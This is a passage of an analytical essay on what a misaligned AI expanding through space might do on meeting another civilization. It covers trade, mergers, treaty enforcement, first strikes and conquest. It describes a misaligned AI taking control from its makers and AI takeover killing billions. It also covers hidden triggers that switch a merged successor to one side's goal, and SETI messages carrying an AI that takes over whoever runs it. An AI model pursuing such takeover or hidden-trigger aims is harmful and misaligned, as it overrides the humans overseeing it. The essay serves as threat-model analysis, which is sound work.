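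A small civilization can gain proportionally more than a large one. Suppose the AI holds ten times as much territory as the other civilization, with the other figures as before. If the other civilization bends all its wire into paperclips, it gives up 1% of its output, and the AI gains the equivalent of 10% of the other civilization's territory. The AI could repay it by engraving half of its own paperclips, which would use up half of that gain. The other civilization would then have songs on five times as many paperclips as it would get from a partner its own size, and its retained value would rise to 1.49 before defence. The AI would end up half a percent better off.

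Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that an AI needs a reason to do even a tiny favour. An AI that enclosed the Sun could leave a gap for Earth's sunlight and give up less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and says Arnault would refuse. The AI in the example engraves songs because it gets paperclips in return and because it would lose more by taking the other civilization's territory.

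### One goal for both

In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compares cooperation between AIs to cooperation between companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems but have to keep managers working for the firm instead of for themselves. Dai suggests that merging might suit AIs much better than it suits companies, because two AIs could create a third to act for both. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai expects AIs to coordinate much more easily than humans can, for example by combining their utility functions.

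A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, which is higher the more the agent prefers that outcome. If *U*ₐ is the AI's function and *U*ₒ the other civilization's, the successor maximizes

*U* = *w* · *U*ₐ + (1 − *w*) · *U*ₒ

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. If the two sides agree on the facts and can use lotteries, any plan that doesn't maximize some such sum leaves room for a change that would help one side without hurting the other. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld reaches a similar conclusion about civilizations that cooperate without ever meeting.

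The weights depend on bargaining strength, but they need not equal each side's chance of winning a war. In one of Tomasik's examples, deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering in them. Each side values total victory at 100 and defeat at 0. The ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, so they expect 80 from a fight and the welfarists expect 20. Compromise can give both of them more, because the welfarists can start with the animals that the ecologists care about least. Tomasik assumes that if the welfarists get *A*, the ecologists can still have

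100 − *A*²/100

The *Nash bargaining solution*, a standard rule in game theory, selects the compromise with the largest product of the two sides' gains over fighting. Here, the welfarists get about 33 and the ecologists about 89. A successor would choose the same compromise if it gave the welfarists' goal a weight of 0.4, which is twice their chance of winning. The weight is so high because the first concessions to the welfarists take very little from the ecologists.

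Diminishing returns make both sides more willing to settle. Bostrom (2024) notes in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. A civilization with such preferences should be eager for a deal, though an AI that knew this could hold out for better terms. The ability to do damage can also improve an AI's terms. If it could ruin half of the other civilization's territory, that civilization would gain less from fighting, and a successor built to serve both sides' goals would make more paperclips. Forethought warns that some groups might commit to producing things that others consider bad unless the others make concessions, and that they might carry out some of those threats.

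Two maximizers with linear returns run into a technical problem. Tomasik suggests that if a paperclip maker has twice the power of a staple maker, the combined goal should count paperclips twice as heavily as staples, which would send two thirds of the resources to paperclips. Taken literally, that goal leads to no staples at all, because at equal cost another paperclip always scores higher. The two could instead bargain over the odds of a draw and let the draw decide whose goal dominates. They could also build diminishing returns into the successor's goal. If it maximizes

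*w* · log(*x*) + (1 − *w*) · log(1 − *x*)

where *x* is the share of territory used for paperclips, the best choice is *x* = *w*, so a weight of two thirds produces a two-thirds share.

Tomasik adds in a footnote that two such sides, if their goals are completely exclusive, don't care whether they get two thirds of everything for certain or a two-thirds chance of all of it. Some agents might prefer to gamble, though Tomasik thinks they are rare. If an agent valued a mind by the square of its size, an even chance of using all the matter for one mind would be worth twice as much as using half of it for certain. Such agents would still do better to draw lots than to fight.

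Two maximizers might prefer merging to guarding a border because the merged successor needs no defences between its halves and can put each galaxy to its best use. Merging also removes the commitment problem that can cause a treaty to fail, since there is no longer a separate neighbour that could grow stronger and break the agreement.

An AI produced by training may not have a well-defined utility function. It could still help design a successor whose goals it accepted. An AI that has kept its goals stable for a hundred million years has probably written them down in some form, though that is a guess. A civilization made up of many independent minds would have more trouble, because someone would have to agree on behalf of all of them.

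Two civilizations also could not merge everywhere at once. If the successor begins at the point of contact, news of it takes 500 million years to reach the centre of a territory with a radius of 500 million light-years. Each region along the way has to decide whether the newcomer is the agreed successor or an invader that claims to be. Unless the probes left home with a way to recognize a genuine merger, their safest course is to refuse the merger.

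### Checking and enforcing a deal

Before merging, each side would want to inspect the other's design to learn what it values and whether it would keep its word. A design proves little by itself, because its owner may be running something else. The two sides could build a joint successor from parts that both had tested, then hand over their territory in stages. One of them might still hide a trigger that later switched the successor to its own goal, or keep a fleet in reserve. Engineers with mature technology could probably guard against the trigger, because both sides can examine the same machine. A hidden fleet is harder to rule out, because someone would have to search all of the other side's territory, which might span a million galaxies.

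Tomasik asks what would stop whoever controls a distant galaxy from destroying the inspectors sent there, and doubts that anyone could verify that they hadn't. He thinks a deal might work better if supporters of both sides lived in every galaxy and kept each other in check. That would make the deal easier to police, but it could also make a war easier to start, because a settlement strong enough to enforce a treaty from inside a galaxy is also a good base for a surprise attack on it. Two civilizations that rely on distance for their safety may therefore prefer deals they can check from their own side of the border.

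A trade can enforce itself if each side stops cooperating once it sees the other cheat. Suppose the AI quietly stops engraving and the other civilization finds out after a delay *T*. The AI saves 1% of its output from the start, and it loses the equivalent of 10% once its partner stops making paperclips. If the arrangement could have run for another *H* years, cheating pays only if

0.01*H* > 0.10(*H* − *T*)

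which means that *H* is less than about 1.1*T*. For partners 10 million light-years apart, with no delay except light's, cheating pays only in the last 11 million years of a relationship that might last a hundred billion.

Light delay is therefore a small obstacle for patient traders but rules out impatient ones. An AI that values each year's results less than the previous year's will keep this deal only if the yearly drop is smaller than about one part in four million.

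Those last 11 million years can also undermine cooperation in the earlier ones. If both sides know exactly when the relationship will end, each expects the other to cheat near the end. Good behaviour just before that earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier stage, back to the first. This is a standard result about repeated games with a known last round. Cosmic expansion does set a limit for partners in different galaxy clusters, but uncertainty about when the last useful exchange will be weakens the argument.

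Detecting a breach may be a bigger problem than the wait for news of it. An engraving can't in practice be read from 10 million light-years away, so the partners need inspectors or must trade in things that are visible from a distance. If two civilizations of equal size can check only the galaxies within 50 million light-years of a border, then in the example of a territory 500 million light-years in radius with neighbours on every side, they can check 27% of the galaxies. The gain from trade therefore falls from 0.09 to about 0.024.

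In his talk, Sandberg also pointed out that when the two sides of a deal can't act simultaneously, whoever delivers first may get nothing back. Delivering in small instalments limits the risk, but each round takes a long time. Tomasik imagines a congress for the Virgo Supercluster, a region of galaxies 110 million light-years across that includes the Milky Way. He calculates that it could hold about 10,000 rounds of talks in a trillion years, but acknowledges that this ignores the expansion of space. If expansion cuts clusters off from one another after about 100 billion years, there is time for only about 900 rounds.

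Over such periods, either side's goals may change. Tomasik thinks it would be very hard to keep the goals of a learning system fixed for billions of years, and goals may diverge between galaxies that are out of contact. A successor that no longer wants paperclips has no reason to keep a deal that provides them. In a trade, the partner then loses 1% until it notices, and the deal ends. If the two sides have merged and their successor's goals change, neither original party can take its territory back.

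Some pairs of goals offer nothing to trade. In Bostrom's example, an AI that wants high reward for itself gains nothing when someone else builds another machine that gets high reward, so a trading partner would have to deliver the reward to that AI itself. A civilization that considers every paperclip a harm may find that anything it offers a paperclip maker makes things worse by its own standards. Tomasik points out that offering people money for something they hold sacred can make them less willing to compromise, although they may accept another sacred thing in exchange. Two sides with nothing to trade can still usually agree on a border.

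### Rules set by older powers

Deals would be easier to enforce if a stronger party backed them. Bostrom argues that there is probably a *cosmic host*, an entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. It might consist of galaxy-spanning civilizations, other superintelligences, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. The host may uphold norms that newcomers have moral and practical reasons to respect. These norms could arise because advanced minds come to share values, because neighbours settle on rules as people do, or because distant parties predict one another's choices and adjust their own.

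Bostrom notes that two countries at war may both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop. He also suggests that a new AI whose goals differ from the host's could still be welcome as a "valuable trading partner" if it cooperates. Whether it cooperates may matter more to the host than its goals.

How much this would help the other civilization depends on how the host weighs competing interests. Bostrom lists several possibilities, including one vote per civilization, one vote per joule of available energy, and extra votes for older or more powerful civilizations. If the AI holds a million galaxies and the other civilization holds ten, the first rule gives them an equal say, while the second gives the AI about 99.999% of the votes.

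The case that a cosmic host exists is stronger than the case that it could enforce a treaty between the two sides. Much of Bostrom's argument depends on an infinite universe, other universes, or the possibility that we live in a simulation. He says it is far from certain, and arguably not even likely, that the observable universe contains other civilizations. Someone running a simulation could intervene anywhere in it, but a civilization whose ships and signals can never reach the border can't enforce anything there. A civilization within reach is still limited by the speed of light. If it is 500 million light-years away, it learns of a broken treaty 500 million years later, and its forces, travelling at half the speed of light, arrive a billion years after that.

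Even a power close enough to act might not produce a norm. If it can impose a rule with almost no effort, the others are only obeying orders and may stop when it weakens. A norm lasts because many parties of similar strength expect one another to keep it and can punish those who don't. At a frontier, they can punish only violations they can observe, so a norm would probably protect the border better than anything deep inside a civilization's territory. Civilizations with different origins may also reason too differently to settle on the same rules. Bostrom allows that the members of the host might work against one another.

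A more modest version of the idea needs only several neighbours of similar strength. If an AI breaks a treaty with one of them, the others have a reason to distrust it, and the news can reach them faster than the AI can expand. If two civilizations can ally against a third, as Hanson expects, a known treaty breaker is an obvious target. This reasoning is ordinary game theory, but it assumes that the neighbours would believe the victim's account over the AI's, which is a guess.

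### When retained value exceeds 1

The figures in the table are invented. They combine the earlier examples, with two civilizations of equal size and linear returns. Defence uses 3% of the other civilization's resources without a treaty, 1% with one, and nothing after a merger.

| Arrangement | Retained value |
|---|---|
| Armed border, no agreement | 0.97 |
| Border treaty | 0.99 |
| Treaty, with trade near the border only | 1.01 |
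| Treaty, with trade everywhere | 1.08 |
| Merger, half of all territory used mainly for the other civilization's goal | 1.09 |
| Merger, 40% used mainly for its goal | 0.91 |
| Merger, successor serves only the AI | 0 |

The other civilization can gain from contact, because some of the AI's galaxies now produce things that civilization values. But the merger on equal terms beats full trade by only 0.01, and it puts everything at risk. If there is more than about a 1% chance that the merged successor will serve only the AI, the other civilization does better to keep its own territory and trade. If it could trade only near the border, merging would be better as long as that risk stayed below about 7%.

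In this example, a merger must also use about 45% of the combined territory mainly for the other civilization's goal just to match what that civilization would get from undisturbed peace. If it holds only a few galaxies and can't defend them, it has little power to insist on such terms and may accept far less than it held at contact.

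## The view that the stronger side absorbs the weaker

Civilizations that began separately, perhaps hundreds of millions of years apart, have no obvious reason to be similar in strength, though most of the reasoning about borders, wars and treaties starts from that assumption. Soares guesses that many aliens would trade with humanity only grudgingly and would kill us if we were weaker.

In Fearon's bargaining model, a large gap in strength makes the terms of peace lopsided. Suppose the AI has a 97% chance of winning the other civilization's territory in a war, and its losses from fighting would equal 5% of the territory's value, while the other civilization's would equal 1.5%. The AI then expects a net 92% of the value from fighting, and the other civilization expects 1.5%. Both prefer peace if the other civilization keeps between 1.5% and 8% of its territory, so it could lose nearly all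 of it without any fighting.

### How the sides could be unequal

One gap between the two sides is age. *Contact Inequality* (Kipping, Frank and Scharf, 2020) argues that humanity's first contact will probably be with an older civilization. It assumes that lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, with short-lived civilizations common and long-lived ones rare, and that the chance of contact rises in proportion to age. If the average lifetime equals the listener's own age, only 37% of civilizations last longer than the listener has, but they account for 74% of contacts. The conclusion holds as long as the average lifetime could be at least 2.7 times humanity's present age.

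One side at a frontier is always older, so the size of the age gap is what matters. If starting dates were spread evenly over 500 million years, two civilizations would have only a 2% chance of starting within 5 million years of each other.

A gap in intelligence could matter more. Soares imagines a humanity that never builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Soares gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens eventually overpower this humanity, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens does, and a 20% chance that humanity keeps control of its territory. Soares reasons that human brains, which hold fewer than ten items in working memory, could not compete with minds that attend to millions of complex thoughts at once.

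These numbers are guesses, which Soares describes as rough and unstable. The split depends on another guess, that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. The 20% also includes any future in which nobody arrives, so the implied chance of defeat if a meeting does happen is at least 80%.

Another civilization that had spread without building superintelligence would be just as weak against an AI from Earth. Such civilizations may be rare, because a species that can settle galaxies has had millions of years to build superintelligence. Soares finds it implausible that humanity would never build it.

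Even an AI could meet a more capable one. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) argues that a probe's AI in this position could not, in general, fully interpret the other AI's actions or prove that its own responses were safe. An AI designing a successor smarter than itself faces the same difficulty, because it can't predict exactly what the successor will do. But this result concerns the general case, so the weaker probe may still be able to act safely in simple cases, for example by ignoring everything the other AI sends.

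### Striking before the other side is ready

The defender's advantage in Millidge's model depends on having scattered beforehand, because a civilization that still lives on planets and in swarms close to its stars is a much easier target. Millidge's 10³⁵-watt beam delivers enough energy to blow apart an Earth-sized planet in about 2.5 milliseconds. In principle, it could destroy one such planet at each of a hundred billion stars in about eight years, not counting the time needed to aim. The stars themselves would survive almost untouched, so the attacker could then settle around them.

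In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (2011), Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman argue that aliens who notice humanity's growth are most likely to strike pre-emptively early in its expansion, because humanity may become harder to destroy as it spreads. Even a civilization that valued all others equally might destroy a fast-growing one to protect the rest. By the same reasoning, the other civilization might attack the AI while the AI still held only a few star systems.

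Light delay makes such an attack difficult from another galaxy. At Andromeda's distance, the attacker's information about its target is 5 million years old when the beam arrives. If Hanson is right that technology matures within a few million years, a civilization that looked primitive when the attacker took aim may have spread out by then. A first strike therefore mainly threatens civilizations that already share a galaxy with the attacker, and mature ones that have chosen not to prepare.

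Staying clustered can be reasonable. Suppose scattering uses up 5% of a civilization's value, and a surprise attack would take everything from a civilization that had not scattered. Scattering is then worthwhile only if an attack is more than 5% likely. A civilization that was 97% sure nobody would attack would do better to stay clustered, though a few such civilizations would be attacked.

Seeing a neighbour would change the calculation. Even between fast expanders, the leading probes can detect the other side tens of millions of years before the frontiers meet, which leaves enough time to scatter near the border. Surprise is likely only if one side doesn't look or the other can hide an expansion that covers thousands of galaxies.

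### Programs that take over whoever runs them

A signal can arrive long before any ship. *What do you think of the Dark Forest theory?* estimates how much space this exposes to attack. If a civilization expands at 90% of light speed, about 27% of the volume its signals have reached is still beyond its frontier. At 99%, the figure is about 3%. The same formula gives 87.5% at half the speed of light, so signals matter most to civilizations that expand slowly.

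Turchin's *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* describes how an attack on a civilization like ours might work. (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.) A bright beacon, such as a star that dims in an obviously artificial way, draws astronomers' attention to a weaker transmission nearby. The transmission uses pictures to teach a simple language and then to show how to build a basic computer. The rest of the message is a program for that computer. Turchin suggests a rate of 100 bits a second, or about 3 gigabits a year.

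The message also needs bait, such as a promise of cures, power over rivals, protection from an invented enemy or access to a galactic network. The program is an AI that, if someone runs it, takes over the civilization and uses its resources to send the message onward. Turchin argues that harmful messages would probably come to outnumber honest ones because each success creates another sender. The attack works only if such an AI is small enough to transmit, and it is worthwhile mainly where distances are large and ships are slow.

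A commenter on *What do you think of the Dark Forest theory?* objects that the senders could not know anything about the receiver's computers. The reply is that people might do the necessary work themselves if they believed the offer. The essay still estimates only a 0.1–0.2% chance that such a message causes human extinction in the next thousand years, and calls this result "highly non-robust". It assumes a 99% chance that at least one of several objections makes the risk minimal, and a 10–20% chance of extinction if none of them does.

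*Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) argues that nobody can make a complex message safe with certainty, so a cautious receiver would have to destroy it. A mature civilization could presumably make the risk from any one message tiny, but a large civilization faces the choice many times. If each of a million galaxies independently has a one-in-a-million chance of running the program, there is a 63% chance that at least one does.

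The AI would then have a base behind the border, although the neighbouring galaxies would still be armed and might notice the change. A civilization could avoid most of this risk by refusing to run foreign programs. But a less advanced civilization would be the most tempted to run them, because it has the most to gain from foreign designs, and it is also the least able to check them.

A message could also do harm without containing a program. Baum and colleagues suggest that contact with far superior technology and beliefs might demoralize a society until it collapsed, even if the strangers were friendly. They are writing about present-day humanity and drawing on what has usually happened to Stone Age cultures on Earth. We can only guess whether a civilization that had already settled thousands of galaxies would react the same way.

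### Numbers at close quarters

If the two sides do fight at close range, a moderate advantage in numbers can be decisive. The engineer Frederick Lanchester described a battle between two forces, here called Red and Green, with two equations:

d*R*/d*t* = −*gG*  and  d*G*/d*t* = −*rR*

In *Lanchester's square law*, *R* and *G* are the numbers of units on each side, and *r* and *g* are their effectiveness, the rate at which one unit destroys enemy units. The quantity *rR*² − *gG*² stays the same throughout the battle, so the side with the larger value of effectiveness times the square of its numbers wins. A force outnumbered three to one therefore needs to be nine times as effective to fight on equal terms.

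*Exploring Fermi's Paradox Using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer, 2024) gives an example in which Red has 3,000 units with an effectiveness of 0.1 and Green has 2,000 with an effectiveness of 0.3. Red's strength is 0.1 × 3,000², or 900,000, and Green's is 0.3 × 2,000², or 1,200,000, so Green wins with 1,000 units left. If Green's units arrived in two groups of 1,000, however, Red could destroy the first group before the second came, and would win with about 1,700 units left.

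Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer used this law in a simulation of a small galaxy with 200 habitable planets. Each inhabited planet has a population, an environment and a level of technology that change over time. A planet that passes certain thresholds sends settlers to its nearest neighbour. If that neighbour is already inhabited, the settlers fight part of the local population, and the winner takes the planet. Each side's technology determines how effectively it fights.

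Runs with two civilizations ended in one of three ways. When both started at about the same time, each took roughly half the galaxy. When one started slightly earlier, it either wiped out the younger one or left it with a few planets. The paper connects these survivors with the *zoo hypothesis*, the idea that advanced civilizations deliberately leave others alone. In the model, however, the larger civilization stops because its planets have used up their limited settlement attempts or have no suitable targets nearby, not because it chooses to spare anyone.

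Both the law and the simulation assume that the two sides fight at close range. In Lanchester's equations, every unit can find an enemy and fire on it immediately. In the simulation, all the planets of a civilization share new technology at once, and settlers fight for a planet after reaching it. These assumptions don't suit a war between galaxies, where attackers arrive in separate waves and aim with information that is millions of years old. If attackers fire blindly into a large region, their strength also grows only in proportion to their numbers, not to the square of their numbers. The square law is more useful for a galaxy that both sides have entered, or for the final stage of an invasion.

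Encirclement could give an attacker such an advantage. If a civilization expanding at 0.9 of light speed encloses one expanding at 0.6, as in the crystal model, it can attack from every direction. The slower side has nowhere to flee and no route for an ally's forces, though being surrounded doesn't by itself take away anything it held at contact. If their homes are a billion light-years apart, the faster side eventually holds about 1,100 times as much space, but most of that space is too far away to supply the fighting.

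### Peace in exchange for changed values

A stronger side might let the weaker one live and keep its territory on condition that it changed what it wanted. Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* depicts such an offer, though he wrote it partly to illustrate points in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true.

In the story, a human starship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters consider it a moral duty to eat most of their own children, who are conscious and die in pain. The Superhappies have far better technology than the other two species and cannot bear suffering in anyone. They propose that all three species change. The Babyeaters would eat only children who were not yet conscious, and humans would give up physical pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. In return, the Superhappies would acquire a sense of humour and learn to make art that humans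 enjoy. To compensate the Babyeaters, humans and Superhappies would also have extra infants and eat most of them before they became conscious.

The Babyeaters refuse, so the Superhappies destroy their ship and prepare to change the species by force. In one of the story's two endings, humanity accepts the offer, and many people kill themselves before the change. In the other, the crew sets out to blow up a star with 15 billion people living around it to cut the only route to the rest of humanity.

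The weaker species can't refuse the Superhappies' plan and keep what they have, although the plan resembles a voluntary merger in that it combines the goals of all three species and compensates each for what it gives up. In the comments on *Three Worlds Decide*, the chapter where the offer appears, one reader argues that the plan is not a fair compromise, because the Babyeaters would not have proposed it if they had been stronger.

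The story is not evidence of how likely such an offer is. A paperclip maximizer would not care whether its neighbours suffered, but it might still want to change them, because neighbours who wanted paperclips would make them willingly and without guards. If it invaded instead, they might ruin their galaxies before it could take them.

### A ceiling on technology

The main reply to the case for absorption is that technology may have a limit. Physics already sets some limits, such as the speed of light and the energy in a kilogram of matter. If all engineering runs into limits like these, a civilization that has been mature for 500 million years may have no better weapons than one that has been mature for 50 million.

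Soares accepts this argument despite giving a humanity without superintelligence such poor odds. If humanity had an aligned superintelligence, he would expect no significant violent conflict with other spacefaring civilizations. Both sides would have reached the highest possible level of technology before they met, and neither could easily destroy a rival that held many galaxies.

In the simulation by Hanson and colleagues, a quarter of civilizations meet a neighbour within 490 million years of their birth. This gives a rough idea of how often one side would still be immature. If the meetings are spread evenly over that period and technology takes 5 million years to mature, only about one civilization in 400 meets a neighbour before its technology matures. If technology takes 100 million years to mature, the figure rises to about one in 20.

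Very small civilizations would also be uncommon at contact. With Ord's density of galaxies, a civilization expanding at half the speed of light spreads over about ten galaxies in 26 million years, and about one in 75 meets a neighbour before then. A civilization that first meets a neighbour after 490 million years holds about 65,000 galaxies. These figures depend on a disputed model, but they suggest that even civilizations of very different ages would usually both be mature when they meet.

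A ceiling would not make the two sides equal in every way. A civilization that refused to build superintelligence might never get near the ceiling, and one that reached it could still neglect its defences. It is also unclear whether skill at strategy and persuasion has a ceiling, as engines do. If it doesn't, an older AI might remain better at finding a message or offer that its neighbour would accept to its own harm.

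### What survives

If the AI wins and uses every atom for its own goal, the other civilization's retained value is zero. The AI needs a reason to leave anything behind. For example, the loser may still be able to do some damage, or the AI may want to learn from it before meeting other civilizations.

The AI might leave the other civilization a reserved enclave. Suppose that civilization held ten galaxies, with a trillion stars in all, and the AI leaves it one star. If value is proportional to the number of stars, its retained value is one trillionth. If each tenfold increase in the number of stars instead adds as much value as the first star did, its retained value is one thirteenth, or about 0.08, and keeping a whole galaxy would raise that to 0.92. These figures assume that the enclave lasts, but the AI could take it back once it no longer had a reason to leave it alone.

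Stored records take up much less room. An AI might keep them because knowing how one civilization thought could help it deal with the next. A civilization that wanted its ancestors' songs to survive would get something from a single archive, though far less than if it wanted only one copy. A civilization that cared about living minds would get nothing from the records unless someone used them to bring those minds back to life.

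The AI might also keep a few members of the other civilization alive. Baum and colleagues quote the geographer Jared Diamond's warning that aliens might stuff humans as museum specimens or enslave them. They also cite Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan's suggestion that aliens might keep people for entertainment, as people keep sea lions. Captivity is a kind of survival, but the captives might have preferred that their civilization be preserved only in an archive.

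Altered descendants are harder to judge. In the comments on *Three Worlds Decide*, one reader compares forced alteration to a lobotomy that destroys the original person, and says that doing it to a whole species is genocide. Another replies that forcing people to behave differently may be a crime but isn't murder, and suggests changing only the Babyeater children who are not yet conscious, so that no existing mind is altered.

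Retained value, *R*, is judged by the standards the civilization had before the change. If its altered descendants keep all the territory but produce only 60% as much of what their ancestors valued, *R* is 0.6, however satisfied the descendants are. By their new standards *R* could be 1 or higher, but then an AI could make any conquest look harmless by changing what the losers wanted.

Some civilizations might accept part of the alteration because they value their descendants' freedom to change their minds. They would have less reason to accept changes that their descendants would make only under pressure from the AI. If the other civilization is itself an AI with one fixed goal, replacing that goal means it gets nothing it wanted, except what the new goal happens to produce.

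## Whether it matters if a misaligned AI or humanity leads the expansion

We can compare two possible expansions from Earth that meet the same civilization at the same place. A misaligned AI directs the AI-led expansion, while humanity directs the human-led expansion together with an aligned AI that serves human goals. Both have a superintelligence to design their probes and weapons, so neither has an obvious engineering advantage. They differ in their goals and in how they are organized.

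Nobody has seen either kind of expansion. Beliefs about them come from the history of one species and from reasoning about how training shapes an AI's goals, so most of the comparison is guesswork. Only a few parts are based on geometry or game theory.

### Starting date, speed and unity

An AI could leave Earth sooner than humanity, because it wouldn't need to consult anyone. Bostrom points out that a difference of a century is negligible on an astronomical timescale. If Earth's civilization and the other one both expand at half the speed of light, even a million years of human deliberation would move the border between them by only 250,000 light-years, a fortieth of the typical distance between galaxies.

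Speed could matter more. If the two homes are a billion light-years apart, expanding faster by one percentage point of light speed moves the border between them by about 5 million light-years, as much as a 20-million-year head start would. Humans might accept slower probes if they insisted on sending passengers, though they could also send fast probes first and passengers later. Slower human expansion would leave the other civilization more room to grow, but retained value doesn't include that room. Speed affects retained value only by changing how strong each side is when they meet, and the effect is probably small.

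It is harder to judge which would be more unified. An AI that copies one goal into every probe should be able to follow one policy along its whole border, while humans often disagree. *What can we say about the cosmic host* reports an argument by Armstrong and Sandberg that even if a dominant society agrees not to expand, splinter groups can launch their own missions once a launch takes few enough resources. Similarly, a human faction with a few galaxies might break a treaty by raiding the neighbours, ending a peace that the rest of humanity wanted.

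A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* disputes this. The commenter expects humanity to build a superintelligence long before it becomes interstellar, and expects that superintelligence to govern all the settled territory so closely that no faction could start anything dangerous. In that case the two expansions would be about equally united. It isn't clear that the other civilization should want a united neighbour anyway, because such a neighbour would keep its treaties everywhere but would also attack everywhere if it decided on war.

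### Wanting more galaxies

An expanding civilization that values each additional galaxy less than the last has less to gain from conquest and more to fear from defeat. Suppose Earth's expansion, whether led by humans or a misaligned AI, holds a million galaxies and is considering a war it has a 60% chance of winning. Victory would double its territory, and defeat would leave it with one galaxy. An AI that values every galaxy equally would attack, because it can expect an average of 1.2 million galaxies from the war. Suppose humans instead gain one unit of value from each tenfold increase in galaxies, starting from zero at one galaxy. They have 6 units now and can expect only about 3.8 from the war, so they would keep the peace.

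Bostrom thinks human values are easily satisfied in this way, and that misaligned AIs may more often have goals that always call for more resources. He also suggests that it could be technically easier to give a superintelligence goals that need only modest resources than to align it fully with human wishes. If developers managed only the first, their misaligned AI would be fairly safe to live next to.

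People who would be content with one galaxy have little reason to compete for the millionth. The humans who care most about distant galaxies are likely to be those with large impersonal aims, such as creating as many happy lives as possible, for whom each galaxy may be worth as much as the last. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes how much a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, resembles a paperclip maximizer. The utilitarian would fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible, and in theory, with enough power, would also break up existing people for their atoms.

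So the least satisfied humans might end up in charge of the frontier. Returns probably still favour human leadership, because the contented majority would have a say in whether to risk a war, but the advantage is smaller than a survey of ordinary people's preferences would suggest.

### Whether an AI would be kind

Soares expects humanity's descendants to be glad to meet aliens, even though sharing space would leave humans with less of it. He thinks much of the value of such a future would come from getting to know minds that are not human and that humans did not make. He imagines space ants who would happily kill humans and lay eggs in their corpses, and who refrain only because humans are well defended. The humans know this but still trade with the ants, find them charming, and draw cartoons about them.

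He also doubts that these descendants would be cruel to aliens who were too weak to fight back, because people have come to care about a wider range of others as they have grown richer and learned more. But he thinks that if humanity's territory were three times as large as its neighbour's, humans probably shouldn't give away stars to even things up. Keeping those stars wouldn't reduce retained value, which counts only what the neighbour already had.

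Soares does not think an AI would develop this attitude automatically. The wish that an ant-queen should have what ant-queens want is a human one, and an intelligent mind can understand it without sharing it. He suspects that humans acquired it through a combination of accidents, in which our ancestors depended on people outside their families, weren't clever enough to calculate the advantage in every dealing, and then changed too quickly for natural selection to shrink their sympathies again. An AI trained to perform well at tasks has a very different history.

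Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agrees that AI takeover would be terrible and gives it about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. But he thinks Soares is too sure that an AI would care nothing for the weak. Humans care at least a little about what powerless creatures want, and they were the only example of general intelligence from which anyone could judge how kind other minds might be. As Soares paraphrases the argument, one might start with a 50% chance that the next kind of mind would also care and argue that down to 10%, but not to 0.1%.

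*But why would the AI kill us?* estimates that a misaligned AI would gain only about a billionth to a trillionth of its resources by killing humanity, so very slight kindness might be enough to save us. The same kindness might protect only a small part of a neighbouring civilization that holds whole galaxies. Suppose the AI has a million galaxies of a hundred billion stars each and could safely take the neighbour's ten. If the AI will give up only a billionth of its own resources out of kindness, the neighbour keeps 100 million of its trillion stars. If it will give up only a trillionth, the neighbour keeps 100,000.

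With linear returns, the neighbour would then retain at most 0.0001 of its value. If each tenfold increase in stars adds as much value as the first star did, the neighbour would retain 0.69 in the first case and 0.46 in the second. Slight kindness could therefore preserve about half of what a civilization cares about or almost none of it, depending on how much that civilization values additional stars.

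However, an AI might prefer, other things equal, that its neighbours survive, and still leave them nothing because it has a use it likes better for every star. It could also give them something they hate. Soares says he might pay five dollars for all fish to get what they want, but not if the same money could help them grow into creatures who understand friendship. Christiano answers that a decent person would ask the fish, notice that they objected, and try something else. Their disagreement is about humans, and it suggests that a weak civilization under human protection might have to worry about humans trying to improve it against its wishes.

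Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, has a different reason to doubt that a misaligned AI would be completely alien. Developers train AIs largely on human writing, so he expects even a badly aligned one to have goals that imperfectly resemble human goals. Barnett accepts that an AI can learn human concepts without adopting human preferences, which is what Soares worries about. Selection also matters, because a misaligned AI leads an expansion only if it was willing to take control from its makers, and the AIs with the most respect for others are the least likely to have done that.

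For these reasons, concern for others' welfare seems to be an advantage of human leadership. The size of this advantage is very uncertain because both sides of the debate extrapolate from one species.

### Spite and moral crusades

Soares thinks the worst futures are more likely to come from conscious aliens than from AIs, because a mind has to share some of our concerns before it can turn them against us. A paperclip maximizer, for example, gains nothing from its neighbour's misery. Soares treats humanity as proof that a conscious species can be sadistic, and many humans have enjoyed seeing their enemies suffer. He still thinks there is almost no chance that someone will deliberately make everything as bad as possible.

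AIs may be spiteful too, since training that rewards relative success could produce spite. One commenter asked Christiano why an AI with a trillionth part kindness couldn't also have a trillionth part pleasure in its enemies' suffering. He replied that an AI's preferences about humans could well conflict with our own, and that he was only disputing total indifference. Humans would have millions of years to rid themselves of spite if they wanted to. An AI might never have had any, or might have copied it into every probe. It is unclear whether an expansion led by humans or by a misaligned AI would be more spiteful.

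Moral crusading is a clearer risk of human leadership. Carlsmith argues that if we distrust an AI because its values would be dangerous with unlimited power behind them, we should distrust many humans for the same reason. He calls wishes about what others do in a space that is properly theirs "meddling preferences". Any theory that ranks whole universes from better to worse tends to produce such preferences, because it covers everyone's territory. A human government with such a theory might want to decide how its neighbour's galaxies are used, much as a paperclip maximizer would.

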